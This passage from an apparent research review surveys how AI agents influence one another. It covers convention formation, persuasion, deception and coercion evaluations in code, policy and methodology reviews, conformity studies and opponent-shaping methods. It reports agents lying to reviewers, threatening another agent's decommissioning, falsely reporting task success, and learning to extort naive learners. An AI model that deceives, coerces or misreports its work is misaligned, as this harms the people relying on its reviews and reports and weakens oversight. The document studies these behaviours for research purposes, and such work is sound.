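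A better test would measure each model alone and then predict which model's convention a new mixture will adopt. Minegishi and colleagues queried models individually with chosen memories, but did not test such predictions. De Marzo and colleagues did something similar for populations of a single model. They measured how a single agent's choice depended on the size of the majority, and used this to predict how many committed agents would tip a group. The predictions agreed well with the results across nine models.

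The game also leaves out networks and free text. Committed agents are much more effective at network hubs, so a population might well adopt the convention of a small model with many contacts over that of a large model with few.

### AI agents in groups of people

An experiment with people did use free text. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues formed groups of 24 from students at Chinese universities and agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, and each partner described the same abstract figure in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were. The score determined the people's pay. The people knew that a partner might be an AI agent but not how many agents there were.

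| Agents | People | Average similarity of descriptions in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues see three regimes, depending on the number of agents. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the people and help them agree. With 8 or 12 agents, people move towards the agents more than the agents move towards them, but neither side adapts enough for the group to agree. With 18 agents, the group adopts the agents' convention. The shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, but words like "triangle" and "square" dominated it with 18.

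The participant numbers show that only one group played in each condition. If luck can decide which convention wins, it can probably also affect how closely a single group converges. The significance tests don't solve this problem, because members of a group influence one another and so are not independent observations. The dip in the middle therefore needs replication, preferably with more than the one figure used throughout.

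The agents' influence had two sources. Because they all ran on the same model, their descriptions were similar from the start, while the people's varied. The agents also changed their descriptions less from round to round. To test the effect of this persistence, Chen and colleagues ran two more groups with 8 agents and 16 people. They instructed the agents in the high-adoption group to imitate their partners' wording and those in the high-persistence group to keep their own.

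The study measured influence by dividing the agents' contribution to the group's final concepts by their contribution to its final vocabulary. This ratio was 0.60 with the standard instructions, 0.34 with high adoption and 1.30 with high persistence. Persistent agents thus had more influence on the concepts relative to the vocabulary, but the group's similarity fell by another 9.6%. High adoption did not change similarity significantly. The ratio is an imperfect measure of influence, because it also rises if agents contribute fewer words.

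A smaller model had less influence, as in the naming game. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a 7-billion-parameter version, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and the ratio fell to 0.46. They attribute this to the small model's descriptions, which were too inconsistent for people to adopt, so the people converged among themselves.

In a questionnaire afterwards, people in groups with up to 12 agents were less willing to adopt a description if they believed an AI agent had written it. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt such a description, but this result is based on only six people. Those six were less likely to agree with their group's final description than people in the group with 3 agents.

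## Measured persuasion, deception and coercion between language-model agents

Smith and colleagues tested agents that, unlike those in the naming game, are instructed to influence others. In their evaluation, an influencer tries to change a receiver's decision by one of three means, which differ in how they affect the receiver's reasoning.

Persuasion works through arguments and framings, deception through false premises, and coercion through threats and penalties. To deceive, the influencer has to keep its story consistent and know what the receiver can't check. Coercion works even on an AI agent that can't suffer, as long as the penalty affects something the agent depends on, such as a tool or its performance record.

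The test for deception treats a claim as false only if the documents in the scenario contradict it, so it excludes misleading emphasis, omissions and unverifiable claims.

### Five settings

In three of the settings, the influencer submits flawed work and the receiver reviews it:

- In the policy review, a company proposes one of three software features that breach its policy on European data-protection law.
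- In the code review, a programmer submits one of two programs with a hidden flaw.
- In the methodology review, a manuscript about impulsive dogs departs from its pre-registered analysis plan without admitting it.

The reviewer can read the relevant rules and documents, and each agent sends up to four messages. In the fourth setting, two assistants schedule a meeting for their users. Each assistant sees only its own user's calendar. Each user's favourite hour is one when the other has an appointment, and only one hour suits both. The fifth setting tests only persuasion. Two agents do AI research and post findings on a shared forum, and the influencer has a secret goal of drawing the other agent away from its assigned topic.

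Six models acted as influencers in the first four settings. The receivers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B, which Smith and colleagues chose because these models engaged logically and consistently with the scenarios. For coercion, the influencer had extra tools, such as one for filing a complaint against the reviewer. Smith and colleagues concede that a well-designed review process would not give the influencer such power.

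### Why the test needs a baseline

Reviewers sometimes approve flawed work without any pressure. In the baseline runs, the same agent presented the same work with instructions to accept the decision and not argue, and reviewers approved it 8% of the time. When the agent had instructions to coerce them, they approved it 14% of the time. The instruction to coerce therefore raised approval by 6 percentage points, but without the baseline its effect would appear to be 14 points.

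Baseline rates also vary by model. Gemma approved up to 19% of the submissions, depending on which model presented them, while GPT-5.4 Mini never approved more than about 4%. Smith and colleagues therefore compare runs with the same pair of models and the same scenario.

A weakness of the baseline is that its runs end at the reviewer's first decision, whereas an influencer can keep trying after a rejection. Instructions to persuade had raised approvals by only 1.5 percentage points at the reviewer's first reply, but by 19.1 points by the end. The increase grew from 5.0 to 31.3 points with instructions to deceive, and from 0.7 to 5.8 points with instructions to coerce. Some of this growth may come from asking again, an effect that could be measured using a baseline agent that politely resubmits its work.

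### Effects in the three reviews

The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the approval rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy review | 16.2 (15.0 to 17.4) | 36.9 (35.7 to 38.2) | −0.7 (−1.4 to 0.1) |
| Code review | 27.4 (25.7 to 29.1) | 31.4 (29.7 to 33.1) | 13.9 (12.2 to 15.5) |
| Methodology review | 10.4 (8.7 to 12.1) | 13.6 (11.8 to 15.5) | 8.6 (6.9 to 10.3) |
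| All three | 18.9 (18.0 to 19.9) | 31.2 (30.2 to 32.2) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.5) |

The intervals are narrow because there were thousands of runs. But those runs cover only six scenarios, and the intervals don't reflect how much the results would change with new scenarios.

Averaging the published effects over the three receivers gives the following figures for each influencer, with a margin of roughly two points either way.

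| Influencer | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.4 | 42.2 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.4 | 38.9 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.4 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 | −2.9 |

These figures reflect willingness as well as ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of runs, to deceive in 69% and to persuade in 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to coerce in 26%, and the other models almost never refused any of the three tasks.

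The receiver matters at least as much. In the policy review, instructions to deceive raised approvals by an average of 60 points when GPT-5.4 Mini was the reviewer and 53 when Gemma was, but lowered them by 2 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. A model's resistance to deception may depend on the kind of review, since in the code review Claude Sonnet 4.6's approvals rose by 30 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 23.

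The instructions did not cleanly separate persuasion, deception and coercion. Influencers told to persuade made false claims in 57% of runs, compared with 3.5% in the baseline, even though they were told not to invent facts. Honest argument seems to work, because the effect is still 17.7 points when Smith and colleagues count only the runs in which the influencer argued its case and followed the rules.

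The same restriction raises the estimate for coercion from 5.7 to 15.0 points, but it keeps only a fifth of the coercion runs, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. A second method uses all the runs, across which the instruction raised approvals by 5.9 points and the share of runs with a threat by 62 points. If the instruction worked only through threats, a threat would raise approvals by 5.9/0.62, or about 9.5 points. But approvals also rose in runs without a threat, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 6 points.

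Even this may have little to do with the threats themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in the reviews, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98% of its runs. Reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving, and when they rejected work after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. Smith and colleagues point out that a reviewer might still give in to a threat and cite the influencer's arguments to save face.

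Language models judged which runs contained threats or persuasion. On questions about what the influencer had done, human annotators agreed with the models 75% of the time and with one another 68% of the time. The approval rates don't depend on these judgements.

### Scheduling and research

In the scheduling task, the influencer scores 1 for a meeting at its user's favourite hour, 0.5 for one at another free hour, and 0 for a clash or no meeting.

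| Instruction | Favourite hour | Another free hour | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Persuasion won the favourite hour far more often than the baseline, but it also caused so many failed negotiations that the influencer gained nothing on average. Most of the failures came with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the receiver. It offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the influencer usually held out. (The coercion figures aren't comparable, because the influencer was not allowed to compromise and, by mistake, those runs had a limit of 8 messages instead of 12.)

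If the receiver's result is scored in the same way, the two agents' scores add up to about 1 in the baseline, 0.65 under persuasion and 0.87 under deception. Deception raised the influencer's score but lowered the receiver's by more.

In the research task, the secret instruction added 21.4 percentage points (19.5 to 23.2) to the share of runs in which the other agent largely switched topics. The effect depended heavily on which model was the influencer. When the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect was 67 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the influencer and zero with GPT-5.4 Mini.

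### Coercion without instructions

The evaluation shows what agents can do when told to influence others, but not how often they would try on their own. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), from the group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), addresses the second question. An agent needs another agent, Atlas, to finish an office task, and Atlas always politely declines. The first agent can ask again, report the task as done or report that it failed. Its instructions don't tell it to apply pressure.

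Four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Claude models did so in 1 of 60. Claude models also rarely made threats in Smith and colleagues' evaluation. In a variant that hid the scale for rating how much pressure a message applied, the non-Claude models made threats in 109 of 240 conversations when the first agent was Atlas's peer and in 166 of 240 when it was Atlas's manager.

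The scenario makes such threats easy because it specifies that Atlas will be decommissioned if it fails. Some of the threats may be accurate warnings. Since Atlas never gives in, the benchmark can't measure whether threats work.

Lying was easier to prevent. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure. When they had a way to report it, Grok never falsely reported success and Gemini did so once.

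Smith and colleagues' design also can't show whether influence lasts, because a review ends when the reviewer approves, and nobody asks the reviewer about the same work again. An agent that gives in may not have changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise internally. This representation was strong in Qwen3.5-4B, where 8% of agents gave in, and much weaker in a Llama model, where 90% did. The finding doesn't show whether such agents would return to their first answer once the pressure stopped.

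### Peer pressure

Smith and colleagues selected receivers that behaved consistently, and the results might also differ for other receivers. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models without telling any of them to persuade. Two agents classified the same text. If they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and decided again. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (a complete switch), most pairs scored above 0.5.

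The scores varied more with the receiver (a standard deviation of 0.19) than with the agent whose answer it saw (0.10). Answering consistently when alone did not protect a model from influence. Gemma 3 27B, working alone, gave the same answer in all ten attempts for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet it scored 0.89 as a receiver. In 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the other agent's answer instead made the receiver surer of its first answer. When two models from the same family were paired, the larger had no consistent advantage over the smaller, unlike in the naming game.

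In these experiments, conformity means giving up one's own answer for that of a group. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) took questions that 23 open-weight models had answered correctly alone and asked them again after showing the models wrong answers from up to four peers. The table shows how often the models switched to the peers' answer on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

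| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All wrong and stating certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, but even among answers that models had already kept against one wrong peer, a unanimous group overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. More accurate models conformed less on these two tests, while model size made no difference. Peers were less convincing when they said they were certain. In group discussions, however, confident agents tend to have more influence, perhaps partly because they keep their own answers.

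Conformity also depends on who the peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open-weight models face seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels Blue and Green had an effect. In a human experiment they cite, the corresponding rates were 32%, 58% and 8%.

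The two studies differ on whether a lone dissenter reduces conformity. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one correct peer did. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a correct peer from the same group as the majority made no significant difference, and one from another group raised conformity with the model's own group to 21.4%. One possible reason is that a lone dissenter has less influence among seven peers than among four.

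*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to their peers' answers, but hardly at all when the group's answer was far from their own. Ten peers often had no more effect than five.

These rates come from short, artificial exchanges. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cautions that conformity may change when agents have real stakes and competing goals.

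### Resisting bad influence without ignoring good advice

An agent that never changes its answer resists peer pressure but can't learn from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong and how often they corrected a wrong answer when their peers were right. Reflection, a method from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), raised the rate of keeping correct answers by 7.9 points on MMLU but lowered the rate of correcting wrong ones by 15.3. The other four methods that required an immediate answer had the same kind of trade-off.

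Only reasoning step by step before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and only on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, the same method reduced conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

This affects how to read Smith and colleagues' reviews, because they switched off the reviewers' reasoning. Reviewers that reasoned first might well have approved flawed work less often, since they could have checked it against the documents they had. In the scheduling task, the receivers did reason, and deception still got the influencer its favourite hour in 70% of runs, but the influencer could lie about a calendar that the receiver couldn't see.

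## Training one agent to influence how another acts and learns

The language models that persuaded and deceived reviewers were following instructions to do so. An agent can also learn to influence others through training, if doing so raises its reward. One method directly rewards agents for changing what others do next. Opponent shaping instead trains agents to change what others learn, which can affect every game those others play afterwards.

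### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for affecting the actions of others. Agent k's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is the influence bonus, and α and β are weights. For one other agent j, the bonus is

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) log [p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s)]

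The sum runs over agent j's possible actions. The first probability, p(aⱼ | aₖ, s), is how likely j is to take an action in situation s given what k actually did. The second, p(aⱼ | s), averages the first over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. The calculation is counterfactual because it keeps the situation fixed and changes only k's action. If there are several other agents, the bonuses for influencing each of them are added together.

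Suppose agent j goes north with probability 0.9 if agent k moves and 0.1 if k stands still. If k moves half the time, j's average probability of going north is 0.5, and k earns a bonus of 0.37 for either action. If k moves only 10% of the time, it earns 1.24 for moving and 0.025 for standing still. A rare action can earn a larger bonus because it gives the other agent information it didn't expect.

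Jaques and colleagues saw this in Cleanup, a game in which five agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. One agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so its movements signaled to another agent that an apple was outside the second agent's field of view. In the second game, Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when few remain nearby, so greedy agents destroy the supply. The table shows the group's total reward.

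| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No influence bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus estimated with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |
| Earlier method that penalises inequality | 275 | 750 |

The first version of the bonus needs access to the other agents' policies. In the version with a model, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and calculates its own bonus, so the agents can train separately. Agents with any of the three versions did better than agents without the bonus, although these results are for the best settings found. The team also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because that left more for the others.

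The main objection is that the formula for c does not include any agent's payoff. If agent j runs away whenever k approaches, k can earn as large a bonus as it would by leading j to an apple. Both games include a beam that takes 50 points off its target's score. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence without cooperating. In a further test, an agent could release another from a box but gained no apples by doing so. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus did so in 88% of runs. Opening the box helped the other agent, but the bonus rewarded the effect on that agent's behaviour, so trapping a free agent might have earned a bonus too.

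Messages may be safer, because a listener that learns only from the game's rewards can learn to ignore useless messages. Agents that were influenced more by others' messages also received higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would lose its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this protection may disappear when agents meet only once.

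### Looking one learning step ahead

The influence bonus covers only the other agent's next action. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method that accounts for the other agent's next learning step.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when the two agents' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step:

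Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to agent 2's parameters, and η is agent 2's learning rate. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last term is agent 2's learning step multiplied by the effect of that step on agent 1's return. To find out how to change θ₁, differentiate the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. The first term gives the naive gradient. In the second, θ₁ affects both Δθ₂ and ∇₂V₁, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect on Δθ₂, because that is where agent 1 shapes agent 2's learning. The resulting direction is

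∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term has two factors besides the learning rate. One is how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's parameters. The other is a cross-derivative, which measures how agent 1's parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. If either is zero, LOLA is the same as naive learning.

### Why shaping needs a response to past moves

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma from the background section, A's expected payoff is 1 − p + 3q, where p and q are the probabilities that A and B cooperate, so it rises by 3 per unit increase in q. The slope of B's payoff with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so the cross-derivative is zero. LOLA's added term is therefore η × 3 × 0 = 0, and A learns to defect just as a naive learner does.

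The cross-derivative is also zero with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use. With other payoffs, the term can make matters worse. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 5 instead of 4, the cross-derivative would be −1, because B would gain less from defecting if A defected than if A cooperated. LOLA would then make A defect sooner.

This changes when A can respond to what B did in the last round. Suppose A cooperates with probability a after B defects and a + r after B cooperates, while B simply cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, A cooperates in a share a + rq of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

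V_A = 1 − (a + rq) + 3q

V_B = 1 − q + 3(a + rq)

B's slope is now 3r − 1, so A can change what B learns by changing r. The cross-derivative with respect to r is 3, and LOLA's direction for r is −q + 3η(3 − r).

Suppose r starts at 0 and q at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1. The naive part of the direction is −0.5, because reciprocating lowers A's payoff if B's policy stays fixed. LOLA adds 0.9, so the total is 0.4 and A starts to reciprocate. Once r exceeds 1/3, B's slope is positive and B learns to cooperate. The added term for a is still zero because a doesn't affect B's slope, so A learns to stop cooperating after a defection. A is moving towards tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's move.

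Foerster and colleagues found much the same with two learners that could both respond to the previous round. In their game, mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection pays −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners ended up with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, and the naive ones 21%. In repeated matching pennies, where naive learners circle the equilibrium, LOLA learners reached it 99% of the time. Nobody programmed these strategies into the agents, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls such results a spontaneous rediscovery of game theory.

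The choice of learning method is itself a game. The table shows the payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with A's first.

| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| A learns naively | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| A uses LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A does better with LOLA whichever method B uses. Naive learners also do better against LOLA learners than against each other, so here the influence benefits both sides. A more sophisticated learner that expects its opponent to use LOLA gets −1.17 against a LOLA learner, worse than the −1.04 it would get by using LOLA itself. This suggests that agents have no reason to keep adding layers of anticipation, although Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based learners.

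### What LOLA has to know

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. An agent can estimate the parameters by fitting a model to the other's actions, but this makes shaping less reliable. In the Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour and gets 1 point for any coin it picks up. If it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour around 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters and 60% when they had to estimate them.

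The cross-derivative is another difficulty. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent, and estimates of it from sampled games are noisy. LOLA also assumes the other agent is naive, which is wrong if both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. Two LOLA learners can move away from a stable outcome that naive learners would keep. *LOQA* (2024) reviews attempts to fix this, including one that makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent and one that mixes LOLA with a more stable method.

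Finally, LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the other agent. In the example above, once r has reached 0.5 and q has reached 0.9, LOLA's direction for r is −0.9 + 0.75 = −0.15. A then begins to reciprocate less, even though B's cooperation depends on A's reciprocation. A's immediate gain outweighs the loss from one of B's learning steps, but the loss would grow over many steps.

A recent variant differentiates through updates to the other agent's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models how observers revise their beliefs after seeing an agent act, and trains the agent through several steps of this revision. It doesn't reward deception or cooperation as such, so either could emerge if it increases the agent's reward.

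### A game over many updates

Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids LOLA's derivatives by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as a game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes this larger game as follows. Its state consists of both agents' current parameters. The shaping agent's move is to choose its own next parameters, and its reward is the return from playing the original game with them. The other agent then learns from the result, and the next move begins. The shaping agent maximises

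J(θ₁, φ₁) + J(θ₂, φ₂) + … + J(θ_M, φ_M)

where θₘ and φₘ are its own and the other agent's parameters in the m-th game, and J is its expected return. If the other agent's learning rule stays the same, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The shaping agent can find out by trial and error how the other learns, without a formula for its learning rule. However, it has to practise on many learners, each starting afresh.

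M-FOS uses separate networks for playing the game and for deciding how to change strategy. SHAPER, a later method by Akbir Khan and colleagues, uses a single network with a memory that persists from game to game. (ShapeLLM applies a similar approach to language models.)

A longer horizon can give an agent more influence over another, but the agent may use it mostly for its own gain. In the example with A and B, suppose A fixes a = 0 and r = 0.4. B's slope is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so B learns to cooperate all the time, while A cooperates only 40% of the time. A gets 3.6 per round and B gets 1.2, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 3 each. B still does slightly better than it would by defecting, but A takes most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them extortion.

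*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that shows how much the methods differ in this respect. In its prisoner's dilemma, each agent scores 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator scores 5. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches.

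| Method | What it uses about the other agent during play | Score against a naive learner | Naive learner's score | Average against all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA with a fitted model | Actions, payoffs and an assumed learning rule | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 |
| M-FOS | Its policy | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| SHAPER | Past moves | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| DUOS | Past moves | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 |

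The naive learner did nearly as well as LOLA when the two played each other, but the methods with longer horizons exploited it. When M-FOS and SHAPER played each other, they scored only 1.42 and 1.35, so being able to exploit naive learners helped little against another exploiter.

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, searches for a learning rule rather than a strategy. After each match, a network takes what happened as input and outputs how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The researchers trained this network to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches. The opponents were copies of the agent, naive learners, and agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added specially trained exploiters.

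By the final rounds against DUOS, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%. When the team replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated 14.1% of the time. So DUOS gained its influence by changing its strategy as the other agent learned. The naive learner scored 0.90, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. A learner that follows the local slope can miss this, because each small step towards cooperation may look like an improvement.

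DUOS behaved quite differently when playing copies of itself, and both sides cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. It was less successful at shaping its opponent in the Coin Game, where the rule it found was practically the same as an ordinary policy gradient.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* offers an explanation for why agents trained to exploit others would cooperate with each other. Against naive learners, an agent learns to extort, which requires it to reward cooperation to some extent. When two such agents meet, each therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more. If both have r = 0.4 in the game between A and B, an agent that adds a unit of cooperation loses 1 point and gets back 1.2, so both benefit from cooperating more. Training therefore needs both naive learners, against which the agent learns to extort,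 and other shaping agents, with which extortion turns into cooperation.

The paper also introduces a training method, COALA-PG, that corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit. Learning agents usually update their policies after a batch of games, not after each one. One action by the shaping agent therefore has only a small effect on the update, but this effect carries over to every game in the next batch. COALA-PG gives an action the following credit, where B is the number of games in the batch:

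(remaining reward in this game)/B + (average reward over all later games)

Suppose that in a batch of 100 games, a cooperative move loses the shaping agent 1 point now but changes the other agent's learning enough to gain the shaping agent 0.02 points in each of the 100 games that follow. The move gains 2 points in total for the 1 it loses, so it is worth making. A method that counts only the game in which the move occurred and that game's continuation gives a net loss of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 and discourages the move. COALA-PG gives the move a credit of −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01, which is correctly positive. It then sums the contributions from all games in the batch, so that these small effects don't disappear. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game.

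With this method, agents learned to cooperate in a version of Cleanup and in simpler dilemmas. But COALA-PG has no released code, and when Lee and colleagues rebuilt it, they reproduced only its success at shaping naive learners. They did not reproduce its results with mixed partners, which are the results that matter for the explanation of cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, although its team overlaps with the COALA-PG team. The researchers replaced the special training method and the separate naive learners with in-context learning, in which an agent adapts to what it has seen so far without changing its parameters.

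The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a fixed strategy with random probabilities of cooperating. They had to infer which kind of partner they had only from its moves. Each of two training methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other.

The researchers then removed parts of this set-up. Agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that received a description of their partner at the start. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent in the second group already knows its partner's strategy, so it doesn't need to learn during the game. This makes it harder to extort, which removes the pressure that leads to cooperation.

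Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. An agent that had trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it, and two extorting agents that trained together became more cooperative. But this last step was unstable with one of the two training methods, and some pairs went back to defecting. The experiments used small networks and one game, and did not include language models. The researchers expect the approach to scale to language models because they also adapt in context and train on varied data.

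### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, simplifies shaping in another way. It leaves the policy gradient formula as it is and only replaces the advantage, the measure of how much better than average an action turned out. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give a formula that, for two agents, amounts to

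A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγHₜBₜ, where Hₜ = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage at step t, and Bₜ is the other agent's advantage, or the sum of the others' advantages when there are more than two agents. Hₜ summarizes how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

The formula favours actions that help the other agent when an agent's own past has gone better than expected (positive Hₜ), and actions that hurt the other agent when that past has gone worse (negative Hₜ).

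Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have been cooperating half the time, for an average payoff of 2. When an agent cooperates instead of defecting, it lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 3, so A* changes by −1 + 3βγH, leaving aside effects on later rounds. Take β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Three rounds of mutual cooperation, each 1 point better than average, raise H from 0 to 2.44. The change in A* is then +0.32, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. After three rounds of mutual defection, H is −2.44 and the change is −2.32, which is a stronger push towards defection than a naive learner would get.

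This needs an estimate of the other agent's advantage, but not second derivatives or access to that agent's parameters. An agent that can't observe the other's rewards would have to infer them.

Duque and colleagues point out that the method also has a bias towards cooperation that is unrelated to reciprocity. Agents estimate advantages with a second network, which predicts their returns. Early in training, this network lags behind the improving policy and underestimates returns, so results look better than predicted and H tends to be positive. The formula then favours helping others whatever they have done. If βγH averaged exactly 1, this part of the formula would be the same as training every agent on the sum of all rewards.

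The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is less secure for Advantage Alignment than for LOLA. Lee and colleagues reproduced LOLA's results, but their version of Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. The original code for that experiment is not public, so the failure may come from details of their reconstruction.

### A test in a climate-investment simulation

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in InvestESG, a simulation with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, the companies decide what share of their capital to spend on mitigating climate change, and the investors decide which companies to fund. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts destroy some of the companies' capital. These events become more likely over time, but the companies' total spending on mitigation reduces the increase. Each company pays for its own mitigation but all of them benefit,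 so this looks like a social dilemma.

The default version turned out not to be a dilemma. Even investors that cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental records hardly changed the outcome. For a simplified version, the team proved that a dilemma exists only when mitigation is moderately effective. If mitigation does very little, it isn't worth the cost even for the group, and if it is very effective, each company gains by paying for it on its own.

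The researchers therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective. In the original simulation, limiting warming to 1.5°C requires spending 2.3 trillion a year. Risk depends on spending multiplied by effectiveness, so about 33 billion a year would achieve the same in the modified version. The test thus assumes that limiting warming is far cheaper than in the original calibration.

The main comparison was with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, in which each agent maximised its own reward. Some PPO investors also received a reward for supporting greener companies. Without such a reward, Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth and reached the same final climate risk with the least spending on mitigation. Its companies spent money mainly when the risk was rising, and wealth was more evenly distributed among them.

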